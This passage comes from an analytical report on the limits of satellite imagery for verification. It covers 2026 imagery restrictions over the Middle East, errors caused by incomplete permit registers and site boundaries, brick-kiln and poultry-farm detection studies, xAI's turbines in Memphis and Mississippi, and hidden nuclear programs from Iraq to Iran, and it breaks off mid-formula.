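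The largest restrictions so far came with the US and Israeli war against Iran in 2026. On 6 March, Planet imposed a four-day delay on new images of the Gulf states, Iraq and nearby conflict zones. Within a week it had extended the delay to 14 days and added all of Iran. The company said these were its own decisions, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Satellite companies restrict access to Middle East imagery amid Iran war*. On 4 April it began indefinitely withholding images taken from about 9 March onward. This time it said it was complying with a US government request to all satellite imagery providers, as Shakil (2026) reported for Reuters.

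In *'It probably will start a precedent'*, Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation, a space policy nonprofit, said this appeared to be the first restriction of such a large region. The stated aim was to keep Iran from using the images to choose targets. Sam Lair, who studies weapons proliferation, accepted that aim but told CJR that a two-week delay would have achieved it. CJR found no evidence that Iran had used images from US companies, and Iran had its own sources of images.

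Planet reopened access to almost 800 sites in Iran by early July but kept limits on Israel, Lebanon, Iraq and Gaza, according to LB.ua's *BBC* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the BBC's reporting. SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026) notes that analysts could then study images from the blackout period. Planet's satellites had kept collecting images, so the restriction only delayed access to the evidence.

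Vantor, formerly Maxar, also restricted images of the region, and said that such controls can limit who may order new images as well as who may buy old ones. Limits on new orders can leave permanent gaps in the record, because if nobody orders an image of a site on a given day, there will be nothing to release later.

Europe's free images were also delayed. In April 2025, Hunterbrook's *EU Restricts Public Access to Satellite Imagery Over Red Sea* found that Sentinel-2 images of large parts of the Red Sea were reaching the public 24 to 48 hours late. In 2026, US officials asked the EU to delay images of the Gulf, and on 13 July the EU adopted a 24-hour delay, according to Al Arabiya's *EU grants us request to delay satellite images’ release* (2026). Two weeks later the EU withdrew the decision and declared it void, according to Digi24's *CE limitează accesul la imaginile din satelit*.

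The EU had already introduced other delays without announcing them. Bellingcat compared when the Sentinel satellites took images with when Copernicus published them, and found an extra delay of about 24 hours since 28 March over Gaza, part of the West Bank, Israel and the eastern Mediterranean. Libnanews' *Satellite images* (2026) reports that, as a result, images of the two halves of Hebron became available at different times on 26 October. The European Commission confirmed on 5 November that it was applying restrictions but did not say where. Antena 3's *UE întârzie, la cererea SUA, publicarea imaginilor din Golful Oman* (2026) recounts that in May the president of Kayrros, a French methane-monitoring company, had said Copernicus was operating without any restriction. This suggests that even heavy users had not noticed the delays.

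A one-day delay makes little difference to most industrial monitoring. In the earlier example, it raises the average wait for a clear Sentinel-2 image from 10 days to 11. Planet's 14-day delay would raise the average wait for its daily images from 2 days to 16. That would ruin a search for leaks that operators could repair overnight, but it would hardly affect a record of a year's construction. An indefinite hold makes even that record unavailable until the hold is lifted.

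Observers who lose one supplier of images can often find another, though with less detail or reliability. Washington Post reporters counted damage at US bases using satellite images that Iran had published, which they checked against older Planet images and coarser European ones. They found 217 damaged or destroyed structures at 15 sites. The older Planet images also revealed ten that were missing from the Iranian set. The reporters judged the Iranian images genuine, but Iran had chosen which ones to release, so those images alone could not provide a complete count.

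US companies were still limiting images of the Middle East in December 2026, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Коммерческие спутниковые компании ограничивают съемку Ближнего Востока* (2026). The US House intelligence committee had asked for a plan to regulate the whole industry, especially the companies that regularly supply the government. Experts cited in Abdel-Ghani's *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (2026) warned that such limits could push customers toward Chinese suppliers without making US forces safer. The supply of free imagery is also uncertain, because the Trump administration has cut funding for the next Landsat mission and told NASA to study whether commercial operators could take over the work.

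## Errors from incomplete maps, registers and site boundaries

A published image shows activity, but only comparison with a record shows that the activity is undeclared. An analyst will pass over a quarry inside the mapped edge of a mining concession, but may report the same quarry as a violation if that edge is mapped 50 m further west. The reference boundary is the map line or register entry that determines whether activity counts as declared. Someone other than the analyst usually produced it, and the image can't show whether it is correct.

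### Four faults in the reference

Lawful sites can be missing from a register because a clerk lost the permit or because the law doesn't require one. Handan-Nader and colleagues point out that in North Carolina, poultry farms that store manure as dry litter need no separate permit. A large poultry farm missing from the permit records may therefore be operating legally.

Outdated boundaries cause both false alarms and missed violations. If a mine receives permission to expand in March but the analyst's map dates from January, the lawful expansion looks like a violation. Unlawful digging looks lawful if the government has turned that part of the concession into a nature reserve since the map was made. Robinson, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem in *Global Renewables Watch* when they trained programs to find solar farms and wind turbines worldwide. Their labels came from OpenStreetMap,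 a volunteer-edited map, and some were out of date or missing from wind farms still under development.

A boundary drawn too wide can hide violations: if an agency records a company's whole land parcel when the license covers only half of it, digging in the other half will count as licensed. Even careful mappers can disagree about where a site ends. Among OpenStreetMap outlines of solar farms, about 9 percent enclose the whole installation, 18 percent the panels with the land and equipment between them, and 73 percent only the panels. Someone checking whether a solar farm has outgrown its approved area could get a different answer depending on which kind of outline they used.

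A boundary can also leave out part of the facility, such as a waste pond or a power supply on another plot. The analyst may then report that part as a separate undeclared site, or never look at it. One of Handan-Nader and colleagues' images showed barns that could have held either pigs or poultry. When their program recentered the image, a store of liquid manure came into view and the program reclassified the site as a pig farm. North Carolina's permit rules are laxer for poultry, so the image's framing could have determined which rules an inspector applied.

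### What a gap in the register does to a search

A hypothetical country has 1,000 lawful sites and 50 unlawful ones, and a program detects 90 percent of each group. The register lists 90 percent of the lawful sites and none of the unlawful ones. Officials flag every detected site that is not on the register. They flag 90 of the 100 unlisted lawful sites and 45 of the 50 unlawful ones, so only a third of the 135 flagged sites are unlawful. If the register listed 99 percent of the lawful sites, officials would flag 54 sites, 83 percent of them unlawful.

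| Share of lawful sites in the register | Lawful sites flagged | Unlawful sites flagged | Share of flags that are unlawful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450 | 45 | 9% |
| 90% | 90 | 45 | 33% |
| 99% | 9 | 45 | 83% |
| 99.9% | About 1 | 45 | 98% |

The last column follows from a short formula:

share of flags that are unlawful = U / (U + L × (1 − r))

U is the number of unlawful sites, L is the number of lawful ones, and r is the share of lawful sites in the register. The detection rate does not appear because a program that misses a tenth of each group leaves their ratio unchanged. A satellite that detected every site would raise the number of flags from 135 to 150, and two-thirds of them would still be wrong. Better images would therefore reveal five more unlawful sites but would not reduce the number of lawful operators whom officials wrongly suspect.

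The example leaves out the program's false positives, which would add wrong flags. It also assumes that no unlawful site is in the register. If ten of the 50 had registered using false information, comparing sites with the register would not flag them.

An official with access to the permit files can check all 135 flags before accusing anyone, but a newspaper or campaign group without that access has to either ask the operators or publish a list that is mostly wrong.

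### Mines without production records

Public knowledge about mining is similar to the 50 percent row of the table. Researchers spent five years examining satellite images of the world by eye and outlined about 120,000 square kilometers of pits, waste heaps and tailings dams (which hold back the waste from processing ore). According to Pursuit, a University of Melbourne website, they compared these outlines with S&P Capital IQ Pro, a commercial database used in nearly every global study of mining impacts. More than half of the mapped areas had no matching production information. Maus and Werner reported the result in a 2024 comment in *Nature*, summarized in *impacts for half of all mining areas in world are undocumented*, a notice from the Austrian research institute IIASA.

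This is strong evidence that studies based on the database alone leave out a lot of mining. It does not show that half of the world's mines are unlawful, because the database is not a permit register. A mine may be missing because it closed decades ago and has no output to record, or because it belongs to a licensed private company that does not publish its output.

Small mines are a particular problem for both methods. In Eco-Business' *Mapping global mining footprint shows protected areas under threat*, Werner said that artisanal and small-scale mines contribute relatively little to the world's mineral supply but cover a large area. The mapping study the article describes tried to include more of them, but its total was probably still too low.

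Nearly 10 percent of the mine outlines in that study fell inside protected areas such as national parks. Checking mines against protected-area boundaries avoids the gaps in the production database but introduces other uncertainties. Some of the mines may be older than the protected areas around them, and some protected areas may allow mining in certain zones. For mines close to the edge, whether they count as inside also depends on how accurate the mapped boundary is.

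### How much land a small boundary error affects

A concession of 1 square kilometer, if it is square, has a perimeter of 4 km. If its boundary on the map is 30 m too far out on every side, the extra strip covers

4,000 m × 30 m = 120,000 square meters, or 12 hectares

If the mapped boundary is 30 m too far out, it takes in unlicensed land equal to 12 percent of the concession, and an operator could dig a sizable pit there without appearing to leave the licensed area. If the boundary is 30 m too far in, roughly the same amount of licensed land looks unlicensed.

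Errors in the position of the whole map have a smaller effect. If the outline is the right size but lies 30 m too far east, 3 hectares of unlicensed land to the east look licensed and 3 hectares of licensed land to the west look unlicensed. The total area is still correct, so checking the concession's size would not reveal the mistake.

The shape of the site matters as well, because the affected area grows with the perimeter. A concession 10 km long and 100 m wide, such as one that follows a river, also covers 1 square kilometer, but its perimeter is 20.2 km, so the same 30 m error affects about 61 hectares.

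Analysts can allow for such errors by treating activity close to the mapped boundary as undecided. If the true boundary could be up to 30 m away in either direction, the undecided band is 60 m wide and covers about 24 hectares along the boundary of the square concession. Ignoring activity in that band avoids most wrong accusations, but analysts will then miss any operator who expands just past the boundary.

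### How gaps in a list distort measured accuracy

Researchers often test a detection program by comparing its results with a list of known sites. If the program detects a real site that is missing from the list, the detection counts as a false positive, which lowers the program's measured precision (the share of detections that are real). For example, if 90 of a program's 100 detections are real and the list contains 80 percent of real sites, only about 72 detections will match the list, and the measured precision will be about 72 percent instead of 90.

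Handan-Nader and colleagues describe a 2019 test in North Carolina that shows how large the effect can be. A program searched images of the whole state for industrial poultry farms and returned 4,659 locations. People checked all of them and judged 73 percent, or about 3,400, to be real farms. The program found 70 percent of the farms in a census that two environmental groups had compiled by hand, plus unlisted farms equal to another 15 percent of the census total.

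About 600 of the 3,400 real farms were therefore missing from the census. Relying on the census alone, the researchers would have counted those 600 as errors and put the program's precision at about 60 percent. They think the difference in timing probably explains the extra farms, since the groups did their work in 2013 and 2014 and the images dated from 2014 to 2016. The owners were not necessarily hiding the farms.

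A general-purpose map would have been an even worse reference. The US National Land Cover Database labels the sites of 57 percent of North Carolina's permitted industrial livestock farms as cropland and another 27 percent as natural land, such as forest or wetland.

Researchers will also overestimate how many smaller sites a program finds if they test it against a list of mostly large, conspicuous sites, because it will find nearly all of those.

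Differences in site boundaries cause similar errors. If a solar farm's fence encloses 100 hectares and its panels cover 50, a program that marks exactly the panels will appear to miss half the site when researchers compare its result with the fenced area. A program that marks the whole fenced area will appear to have 50 hectares of false detections if the reference map shows only the panels.

Training on faulty labels also makes the program less accurate. Robinson and colleagues discarded 1,350 of 18,502 training images because their solar program could not reproduce the labels even after training on them, which suggested the labels were probably wrong. The share of pixels marked as solar panels that were correct then rose from 21 to 46 percent, while the share of real panel pixels that the program found fell only from 83 to 80 percent.

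### Estimating what neither list contains

Lee, Brooks and colleagues (2021) searched all of Bangladesh for traditional coal-fired brick kilns, a major source of air pollution (*Scalable deep learning to identify brick kilns and aid regulatory capacity*). Official counts omit many of these kilns, some because they break regulations and others because their owners never registered them (Luby Lab, *Assessing brick kilns number, location and use in Bangladesh*).

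The researchers cut images with 1 m pixels into 1.8 million tiles. Their program flagged 7,380 of them, and people who checked every flagged tile found kilns in 6,547 (89 percent). This check did not depend on the government's records, so an unregistered kiln counted as a correct detection.

They also checked a sample of 7,000 tiles that the program had rejected and found kilns in five. The program had rejected 1.79 million tiles in total, so it probably missed about 1,276 that contained kilns (95 percent confidence interval 158 to 2,393). The article reports that the program found 99.9 percent of kiln tiles, but that figure counts only the five misses in the sample. Counting the estimated misses across the whole country lowers the share to about 84 percent.

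The final map contained 6,978 kilns, and a map that the government had compiled by hand contained 7,271. The totals differ by only 4 percent, which could suggest that the maps agree. But when Lee and colleagues paired each kiln with the nearest one on the other map, up to 2 km away, they found only 5,930 kilns on both. Another 1,048 were only on their map and 1,341 only on the government's. (One sentence in the article gives 5,390 matches, apparently a misprint, because only 5,930 fits the other numbers.)

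Two overlapping lists like these make it possible to estimate the total, including sites that neither list contains:

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

Here n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the two lists, m is the number of sites on both, and N is the estimated total. Ecologists use the same method to count fish: they tag some, release them, and see what share of a second catch has tags. In Bangladesh, the program found 5,930 of the government's 7,271 kilns, or 82 percent. If it also found 82 percent of all kilns, its 6,978 must be 82 percent of the total:

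N = 6,978 × 7,271 / 5,930 ≈ 8,556

The two maps together contain 8,319 different kilns, so the formula implies that about 237 more are on neither map. The 82 percent is close to the 84 percent from the sample of rejected tiles, and this agreement is encouraging because the two figures come from different evidence.

The formula is correct only if being on one list makes a kiln no more likely to be on the other. In practice, large sites in open country tend to be on both lists, and small or secluded ones on neither. Suppose there are 500 conspicuous kilns and 500 inconspicuous ones, and each list contains 90 percent of the first group and 30 percent of the second. Each list then has 600 kilns, 450 of which are on both, and the formula gives a total of 800 when the true number is 1,000.

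Sites that neither method can find are an even bigger problem. If another 200 kilns stood under roofs and their owners had never reported them to the government, n₁, n₂ and m would not change, and neither would the estimate. Anyone using the formula to estimate the number of deliberately hidden sites should therefore treat the result as a minimum.

Kilns that avoid registration do not bias the estimate, even if they leave the register badly incomplete, as long as the program finds registered and unregistered kilns equally well.

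Matching errors also bias the estimate. If two records of the same kiln are not matched, m is too small and the estimate is too high. A false match between two different kilns has the opposite effect. The 2 km matching limit could allow such false matches because the country's kilns stand in clusters, but half of the kilns were within 18 m of their nearest counterpart on the government's map, so most of the matches are probably correct.

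### When an unlisted kiln is unlawful

Lee and colleagues assumed that the 1,048 kilns missing from the government's map were illegal. Their visual check confirmed that the kilns existed but could not show whether the owners had permits. The government's mappers may have overlooked some licensed kilns, and owners may have built others after the mapping. The program also cannot distinguish a working kiln from an abandoned one that is still standing.

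The evidence is much stronger in three hill districts where the law bans kilns. Any kiln inside the district border is illegal, so gaps in the register make no difference. The government's data listed 1, 9 and 1 kilns in these districts, and the program found 30, 27 and 19. In the neighboring districts, where kilns are legal, the program found fewer kilns than the government had listed. Lee and colleagues suspect that some owners register a kiln in a legal district and build it in a banned one. If so, the register contains false entries as well as gaps.

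Other rules in Bangladesh depend on distance. One forbids kilns within 1 km of a school, and the researchers found that 77 percent of kilns broke it. An 18 m error in a kiln's position would change the result only if the kiln were almost exactly 1 km from a school. A school missing from the map would matter more, since a kiln beside it could look lawful. The map also doesn't show whether the kiln or the school was there first.

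### xAI's turbines in Memphis and across the state line

In June 2024 the AI company xAI announced that it would build a supercomputer in Memphis, Tennessee, later called Colossus 1, and soon began installing gas turbines to power it. Residents noticed the turbines first, and in August the Southern Environmental Law Center, a legal group that has since represented xAI's opponents, asked the county for any permits. The county had none. xAI applied for a permit for 15 turbines in January 2025, according to the center's *Inside Memphis’ fight against xAI*.

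The campaigners' flight over the site on 9 April 2025 showed 35 turbines. The Southern Environmental Law Center's *New images reveal Elon Musk’s xAI datacenter has nearly doubled its number* gives their combined capacity as 422 MW, nearly as much as a gas power plant in nearby Brownsville. Memphis's mayor replied that only 15 were running. The group says thermal images from a second flight on 24 April showed more than 30 running.

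The images were good evidence that xAI had more turbines than it had applied for and was using most of them that day. They could not show whether the other 20 needed a permit, and so whether they belonged in the register. Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'* reported that county officials maintained the turbines did not require a permit, although the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had long held that such turbines do.

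After the NAACP, a US civil rights organization, gave notice in June 2025 that it intended to sue, xAI removed the turbines that its permit application did not cover. The county approved the other 15 in July. According to the Southern Environmental Law Center, the county also used that decision to adopt a policy that lets companies install and run "temporary" turbines without a permit. The group appealed against the county's decisions, but the local air pollution board dismissed the appeals as moot in December. A month later, the EPA stated that even portable or temporary turbines need permits.

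By then xAI had built a second data center in Memphis, Colossus 2, and put its turbines just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. An affiliate, MZX Tech, had bought the site of a former power plant there in July 2025. The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* summarizes the NAACP's later complaint, which alleges that the companies installed turbines on the site between August and December 2025. The first public sign of the turbines came in November, when neighbors complained about the noise.

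A boundary drawn around the Colossus 2 building would have left out its power plant, and a search of Tennessee's permit records would have missed it too. Clubic's *Le data center xAI d’Elon Musk fonctionnerait avec près de 50 turbines* notes that regulators in two states each oversee half of a single facility. News reports have also confused the two halves. Truthout's *Federal Judge Denies Motion by xAI to Dismiss NAACP Lawsuit*, for example, places the data center, rather than the power plant, in Mississippi.

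Mississippi's regulator knew about the turbines and wrote in July 2025 that it understood they would be "mobile" and "temporary", because each would stay on a flatbed trailer. According to Clubic, this classification allowed them to run for a year without a permit, and the state did not require the company to declare them in advance. On the regulator's view, a power plant of several hundred megawatts could therefore operate lawfully without appearing in the permit records.

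The number of turbines also changed quickly. The complaint lists at least 27 on 7 April 2026, with a capacity of at least 495 MW. In May, the NAACP's lawyers put the number at 33 in Earthjustice's *NAACP Asks Court for Emergency Action to Stop Illegal Air Pollution*. Clubic reported 46, which it said the regulator had confirmed. It also reported that xAI had added 19 between 25 March and 2 May, so an image a few weeks old could have missed more than a third of the turbines.

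In March 2026 the regulator issued a permit for 41 turbines at Southaven. The lawsuit concerns turbines that xAI installed as temporary equipment before it had the permit, and the permit does not settle whether xAI was entitled to install them. Subtracting 41 from 46 therefore does not give the number of unlawful turbines.

The NAACP sued xAI in April 2026. The US Justice Department intervened on xAI's side, citing national security, and on 19 October the court rejected the department's motion to dismiss. Moltzen (2026) reported in *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI* that the department then filed its own claim, asking the court to declare that the department has the power to end the lawsuit.

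On 30 October Judge Debra Brown also refused xAI's request to dismiss the case. She ruled that the turbines are not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's air quality plan, rejecting the argument that they were exempt from permits because they were on trailers. Her decision was not a finding that xAI broke the law. When The Vanguard USA reported it, she had not yet decided whether to order the turbines shut down while the case continues.

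## What satellites found and missed in hidden nuclear programs

A government that builds a secret nuclear plant controls the land, the airspace and the permit office. Outsiders therefore depend much more on satellite images than they did in the xAI case, where neighbors heard the turbines, campaigners flew over them and the matter went before a judge. Governments have tried to hide nuclear plants for decades. In several cases the facts later came out, so we can compare them with what analysts concluded from the images.

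A nuclear weapon needs either plutonium, which forms inside a reactor, or highly enriched uranium. An enrichment plant raises the share of the isotope U-235 in uranium from its natural 0.7 percent to about 90 percent for weapons. Such a plant can look like an ordinary factory because its most revealing equipment is indoors.

| Site | Work began | Outsiders identified it | Delay | What led them to it |
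|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq's electromagnetic enrichment program | 1982 | Mid-1991 | 9 years | A war, inspections and a defector |
| Natanz, Iran | About 2001 | August 2002 | 1–2 years | An announcement by exiles |
| Al Kibar, Syria | About 2001 | Spring 2007 | About 6 years | Contacts with North Korea, then photographs from inside |
| Fordow, Iran | By 2006 | September 2009 | At least 3 years | Western intelligence |
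| Kangson, North Korea | About 2002 | 2018, still disputed | About 16 years | Government sources and satellite images |

For Natanz, Fordow and Kangson, the third column gives the date the site became public. Intelligence agencies may have known about all three earlier, so the true delays could be shorter.

### A visible plant with the wrong label

Iraq offers the fairest test, because after losing the Gulf War it had to admit inspectors whether or not a satellite had found anything. Davis and Kay, who served on the inspection teams, describe the results in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* (1992). In 1982, the year after Israel bombed its Osirak reactor, Iraq began to explore several enrichment methods at Tuwaitha, its declared nuclear research center. It settled mainly on electromagnetic separation, which sends a beam of uranium ions through a strong magnetic field. The field bends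 the path of the lighter U-235 more sharply, separating it from the rest.

The equipment is large and uses a lot of electricity, so it should have been easy to find. According to the Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb*, intelligence agencies had always assumed that satellites and electronic surveillance would reveal such a program early, and that nobody would choose a technique the United States had abandoned after the Second World War.

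Iraq's main production plant was at Tarmiya, 45 km north of Baghdad. The central building measured about 80 by 120 m, large enough that even a camera with 10 m pixels could have detected it. Two buildings beside it held 132 transformers of 1 MW each, and the site had its own 175 MW substation.

Analysts noticed Tarmiya, but during the war they took it for a possible centrifuge plant or missile factory. They learned how important it was by chance, when a US plane diverted from another mission hit the largest building with a few rockets and reconnaissance then showed hundreds of people removing equipment. Bombers later destroyed Tarmiya and Ash Sharqat, a site in northern Iraq with identical buildings.

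Tarmiya lacked some of the usual clues. Its power cables ran underground, and it had no air defenses or rows of fences because the surrounding area was a closed military zone. Davis and Kay put more weight on the failure to consider electromagnetic separation at all, which they call a major intelligence error. Some experts still found its use hard to believe after inspectors had begun to uncover the program.

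The first UN team reached Iraq in May 1991. At Tarmiya it ruled out centrifuges and missiles, and the site's layout and power supply pointed to electromagnetic separation. A defector who left Iraq during the team's visit said he had worked as an electrical engineer on a huge electromagnetic separation project.

Over the following weeks observers saw Iraqis repeatedly burying, uncovering and moving large circular objects that might have been parts of magnets. On 23 June inspectors tried to enter a military facility that held some of the equipment, but Iraq kept them out for three days, and by then the facility was empty. On 28 June they arrived unannounced at another compound and photographed a convoy of about 100 trucks leaving. Iraq then declared its enrichment programs.

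Tarmiya had eight of its planned 70 separators running when the war began. At full output it could have produced enough uranium for one or two bombs a year. Ash Sharqat was a copy of Tarmiya, but inspectors found it still under construction, and the CIA was confident that it had held no nuclear material (*Intelligence Related to Possible Sources of Radioactive Contamination*). The resemblance helped analysts connect the two sites, but they could not tell from it that only Tarmiya was operating.

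Iraq's main site for developing centrifuges, Rashdiya, escaped bombing in the 1991 Gulf War because nobody had discovered its purpose, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks* (2003). The institute published a satellite image of Rashdiya from December 1991 with a resolution of 2 m, which is sharp enough to show the buildings but not the work inside them.

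### A building beside the Euphrates

US analysts had images of the reactor building at Al Kibar, in eastern Syria, for about a year or more before they knew what it was. The *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008) gives the chronology. From 2001, US officials received information about contacts between Syrian officials and North Korean nuclear specialists, and by 2003 they judged that the cooperation was probably nuclear. In 2005 they received indications of a joint project somewhere in the Dayr az Zawr region.

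That clue narrowed the search from a country of about 185,000 square kilometers to a province of about 33,000, mostly desert. Analysts searched images of the province and found a large building they could not explain. The only earlier high-quality image in the archive showed the building already complete on the outside, so they had no good photograph of any construction stages that might have revealed what it was.

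Officials said the building lacked the outward signs of a reactor: a massive electrical supply, heavy ventilation and, above all, a cooling system. Syria had also added thin walls and a light roof, without which the building's outline would have resembled that of North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon. The reactor had never run, so it had produced no heat for a thermal sensor to detect.

The United States identified the reactor from dozens of handheld photographs it obtained in the spring of 2007, some of which showed the reactor vessel under construction. Analysts confirmed that the photographs and the satellite images showed the same building by matching its windows, doors and holes in the walls.

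The satellite images became more informative once analysts knew the site's purpose. Pipes ran from the Euphrates to an underground tank, consistent with cooling a reactor. There were no power lines, so the reactor was not there to generate electricity. When Syria finished the pump house in early August, analysts concluded that the reactor could start without further visible work. Israel bombed it on 6 September 2007. Syria denied that it had been a nuclear site. When Syria demolished the remains in October, it exposed concrete structures that matched the photographs.

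These details come from officials defending their conclusion, but the match between the photographs and satellite images is strong evidence because outsiders could examine it. The officials' claims about how well the analysts would have done without help are harder to check. In a 2008 speech, the CIA director said that a foreign partner's report first identified the building as a reactor, but that his agency would soon have reached the same conclusion without it (text in Arms Control Wonk (2008)). The agency's search had found the building, but the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Shares Information on NK-Syrian Nuclear Ties* notes that, by the officials' account, the decisive information arrived only in the spring of 2007.

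### Natanz, Fordow and Kangson

An exiled Iranian opposition group publicly revealed the Natanz site in August 2002. Commercial satellite images then showed a large site with underground halls under construction, but could not show what Iran would install there. Inspectors saw centrifuges when they visited in February 2003.

The rules of the time also made it hard to say whether Iran had broken any by keeping Natanz secret. A state normally had to send the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) a new plant's design no later than 180 days before nuclear material arrived, so it could spend years building a plant without having to report it. In 2003 Iran accepted a stricter version of the rule, modified Code 3.1, which requires a state to report a plant as soon as it decides to build one. Under this version, an image of an unreported building site is much stronger evidence of a violation.

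The leaders of the United States, Britain and France publicly revealed Fordow in September 2009, a few days after Iran told the IAEA that it was building a second enrichment plant. Because Fordow is inside a mountain, satellite images showed its entrances and the work around them, but not the centrifuge hall. The images were more useful for dating the project. Iran said the project began in 2007, but the IAEA had images showing construction under way in 2006, after an earlier phase of work.

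Analysts disagree about the purpose of a large hall at Kangson, near Pyongyang. Some publicly identified it as an enrichment plant in 2018, while others thought it more likely to be a workshop, perhaps making centrifuge parts. Both groups were studying images of the same building, and no inspector has been inside. In September 2024 North Korea published photographs of a centrifuge hall without giving its location, and several analysts thought they matched Kangson. As at Al Kibar, interior photographs provided evidence that years of overhead images had not, but this time North Korea chose which ones to release.

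### How the IAEA uses images

The IAEA's main reference is the state's own declaration. Under a safeguards agreement, a state reports its nuclear material and the design of its nuclear facilities, and inspectors visit to check both. Satellite images help inspectors see whether a site has changed since the last visit and whether its buildings match the declared design, and help them decide which places to ask about.

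Inspectors can also wipe surfaces with cloths and have laboratories measure the enrichment of any uranium particles on them. If a state says that a plant enriches uranium to 5 percent but the cloths pick up particles at 60 percent, the state has to explain the difference, even if the material is no longer in the building. Satellite images cannot provide this kind of evidence. Inspectors also have to examine the containers to measure the quantity of declared material.

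The declaration also limits what inspectors may look at. Before 1991 they regularly visited the two declared reactors at Tuwaitha while Iraq secretly worked on enrichment elsewhere on the site. Davis and Kay point out that the IAEA's inspections covered declared nuclear material rather than whole facilities. The agency could request special inspections but had never done so, and its directors had a policy against working with intelligence agencies. After the war, UN teams in Iraq used intelligence from satellites and informants to choose where to go.

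In 1997, partly in response to Iraq, the IAEA adopted a model for the Additional Protocol, an agreement that a state can sign alongside its safeguards agreement. The protocol gives the IAEA more information and access to more places, including some where the state has declared no nuclear material. An analyst's suspicion about an unexplained building can therefore lead to a visit. Iran stopped applying the protocol in February 2021, and the IAEA says it cannot give credible assurance that Iran has no undeclared activities unless Iran applies it.

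Satellite images are a small part of nuclear inspectors' work. The Egyptian newspaper Shorouk (2026) reported that in the year before October 2026, inspectors spent more than 14,000 days in the field and worked at more than 1,400 facilities and other locations worldwide.

### Iran since the strikes of June 2025

Inspectors worked in Iran almost daily until June 2025, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026). Israel attacked several nuclear facilities between 13 and 24 June, and the United States attacked three on 22 June. The IAEA stopped its inspections and used commercial satellite images to assess the damage (IAEA, 2025). It had withdrawn its inspectors by the end of June.

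Some inspectors returned later that year, but only to facilities that the strikes had not hit. In October the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said that Iran did not appear to be enriching uranium and that satellites had shown no sign of faster production. PBS's *IAEA chief says Iran isn't actively enriching uranium but movement detected* (2025) reported that satellites had shown new movement at the nuclear sites. An image that shows no activity is only weak evidence that Iran had stopped enriching, because centrifuges run indoors and a small plant may look much the same from outside whether or not it is working.

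The IAEA described what it could and could not see in two reports, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (February 2026) and *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (June 2026). New US and Israeli attacks began on 28 February, the day after the first report.

| Place | What images showed in 2026 | What the IAEA could not establish |
|---|---|---|
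| Tunnels at Isfahan | Regular vehicle traffic at an entrance | Whether the uranium stored there had moved |
| Natanz | Activity before the new attacks, then damage to entrance buildings | The purpose of the activity; what remained inside |
| Fordow | Activity before the new attacks | Its nature and purpose |
| Khondab heavy water plant | Severe damage on 29 March | Whether Iran had suspended all heavy water work |

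Satellite images were good at showing damage. Iran said the plant at Khondab had come under attack on 27 March, and within two days images confirmed that it was badly damaged. But an image of a destroyed entrance reveals little about the equipment behind it, and a truck at a tunnel could be delivering building materials or taking uranium away.

The uranium itself is much too small to track from orbit. The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg enriched to 60 percent when the attacks began. As solid uranium hexafluoride, this would occupy roughly 0.13 cubic meters, less than a bathtub, though the containers take up more room. IAEA head Rafael Grossi said it could be enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran decided to build them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026).

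On 12 June 2025, Iran informed the IAEA of a newer enrichment plant at Isfahan. The attacks began the next day, before inspectors could visit. In November 2026 the IAEA still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it held nuclear material, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity* (2026). Analysts can buy images of Isfahan, but they cannot monitor the plant without knowing where it is.

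Outside analysts face similar limits at other sites. The Institute for Science and International Security's *New Activity at the Esfahan Nuclear Site* (2026) tracks work to clear the rubble of a bombed building and prepare for rebuilding. The institute thinks the building was probably connected with making centrifuges, partly because of when an annex appeared, but Israel had not said what the building was. The institute's *Update on Iran's Mountain Facilities South of the Natanz Enrichment Plant* describes in detail the entrances, roadblocks and new concrete at tunnels near Natanz, but could not establish whether Iran had moved nuclear material inside.

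On 27 October 2026 Grossi told the UN Security Council that the IAEA had seen no sign of repair or rebuilding at the attacked sites. He added that satellite monitoring could not replace access, according to dpa-AFX's *IAEA Calls For Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). His statement does not necessarily contradict the institute's report of rebuilding, because new strikes had taken place in between and the two may have meant different buildings.

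Since the attacks of February 2026, inspectors have resumed work at only one Iranian nuclear facility, the Bushehr power plant. The IAEA says it cannot verify whether Iran has suspended enrichment, the separation of plutonium from used fuel, or work on heavy water. It also cannot verify how much uranium or how many centrifuges Iran has. The number of centrifuges was already uncertain before the attacks, because in February 2021 inspectors lost access to the workshops that make them.

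In November 2026 the IAEA repeated that it could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared nuclear material from peaceful use. This reflects missing evidence and does not mean that Iran has diverted any. But the gap is serious because the IAEA aims to detect within one month if a state diverts roughly enough highly enriched uranium for a bomb, and 17 months had passed since the attacks began. By then the United States, which has some of the world's best reconnaissance satellites, was offering a $20 million reward for information about Iran's nuclear work.

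### The plants nobody has found

The five cases in the table cannot give a success rate, because a hidden plant enters the record only after somebody finds it. The rate depends on an unknown number:

share found = F / (F + U)

If outsiders have found five hidden nuclear plants and missed none, they have found 100 percent of them. If they have missed five, the share falls to 50 percent, and if they have missed 20, it falls to 20 percent. The table of plants found would be the same in all three cases. A list of hidden AI data centers would have the same limitation.

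The delays are misleading for a similar reason. Suppose that several countries began building hidden plants 20 years ago, and that outsiders have the same chance p of finding each remaining plant every year. Among the plants found within T years, the average delay is

1/p − T × (1 − p)^T / (1 − (1 − p)^T)

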